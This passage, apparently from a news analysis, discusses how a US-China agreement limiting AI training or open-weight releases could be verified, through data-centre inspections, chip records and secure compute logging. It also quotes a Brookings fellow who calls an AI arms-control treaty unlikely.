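New agreements would improve verification most for a limit on training. If Beijing and Washington allowed inspectors into declared data centres and kept reliable chip records, outsiders could probably check whether companies obeyed a limit at those sites. Neither government has offered to accept such intrusion. They would also need chips that can securely log the computations they run, and engineers have not yet shown that such logs can withstand tampering by a determined state. Intelligence agencies would still have to find hidden PLA clusters, and they might miss small ones.

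Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times before Shenzhen that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The understanding Bessent described after the summit concerns military decisions, which outsiders have almost no way to check. Neither government has asked the other for a promise about releasing open-weight models, although both could check such a promise the day a model came out.
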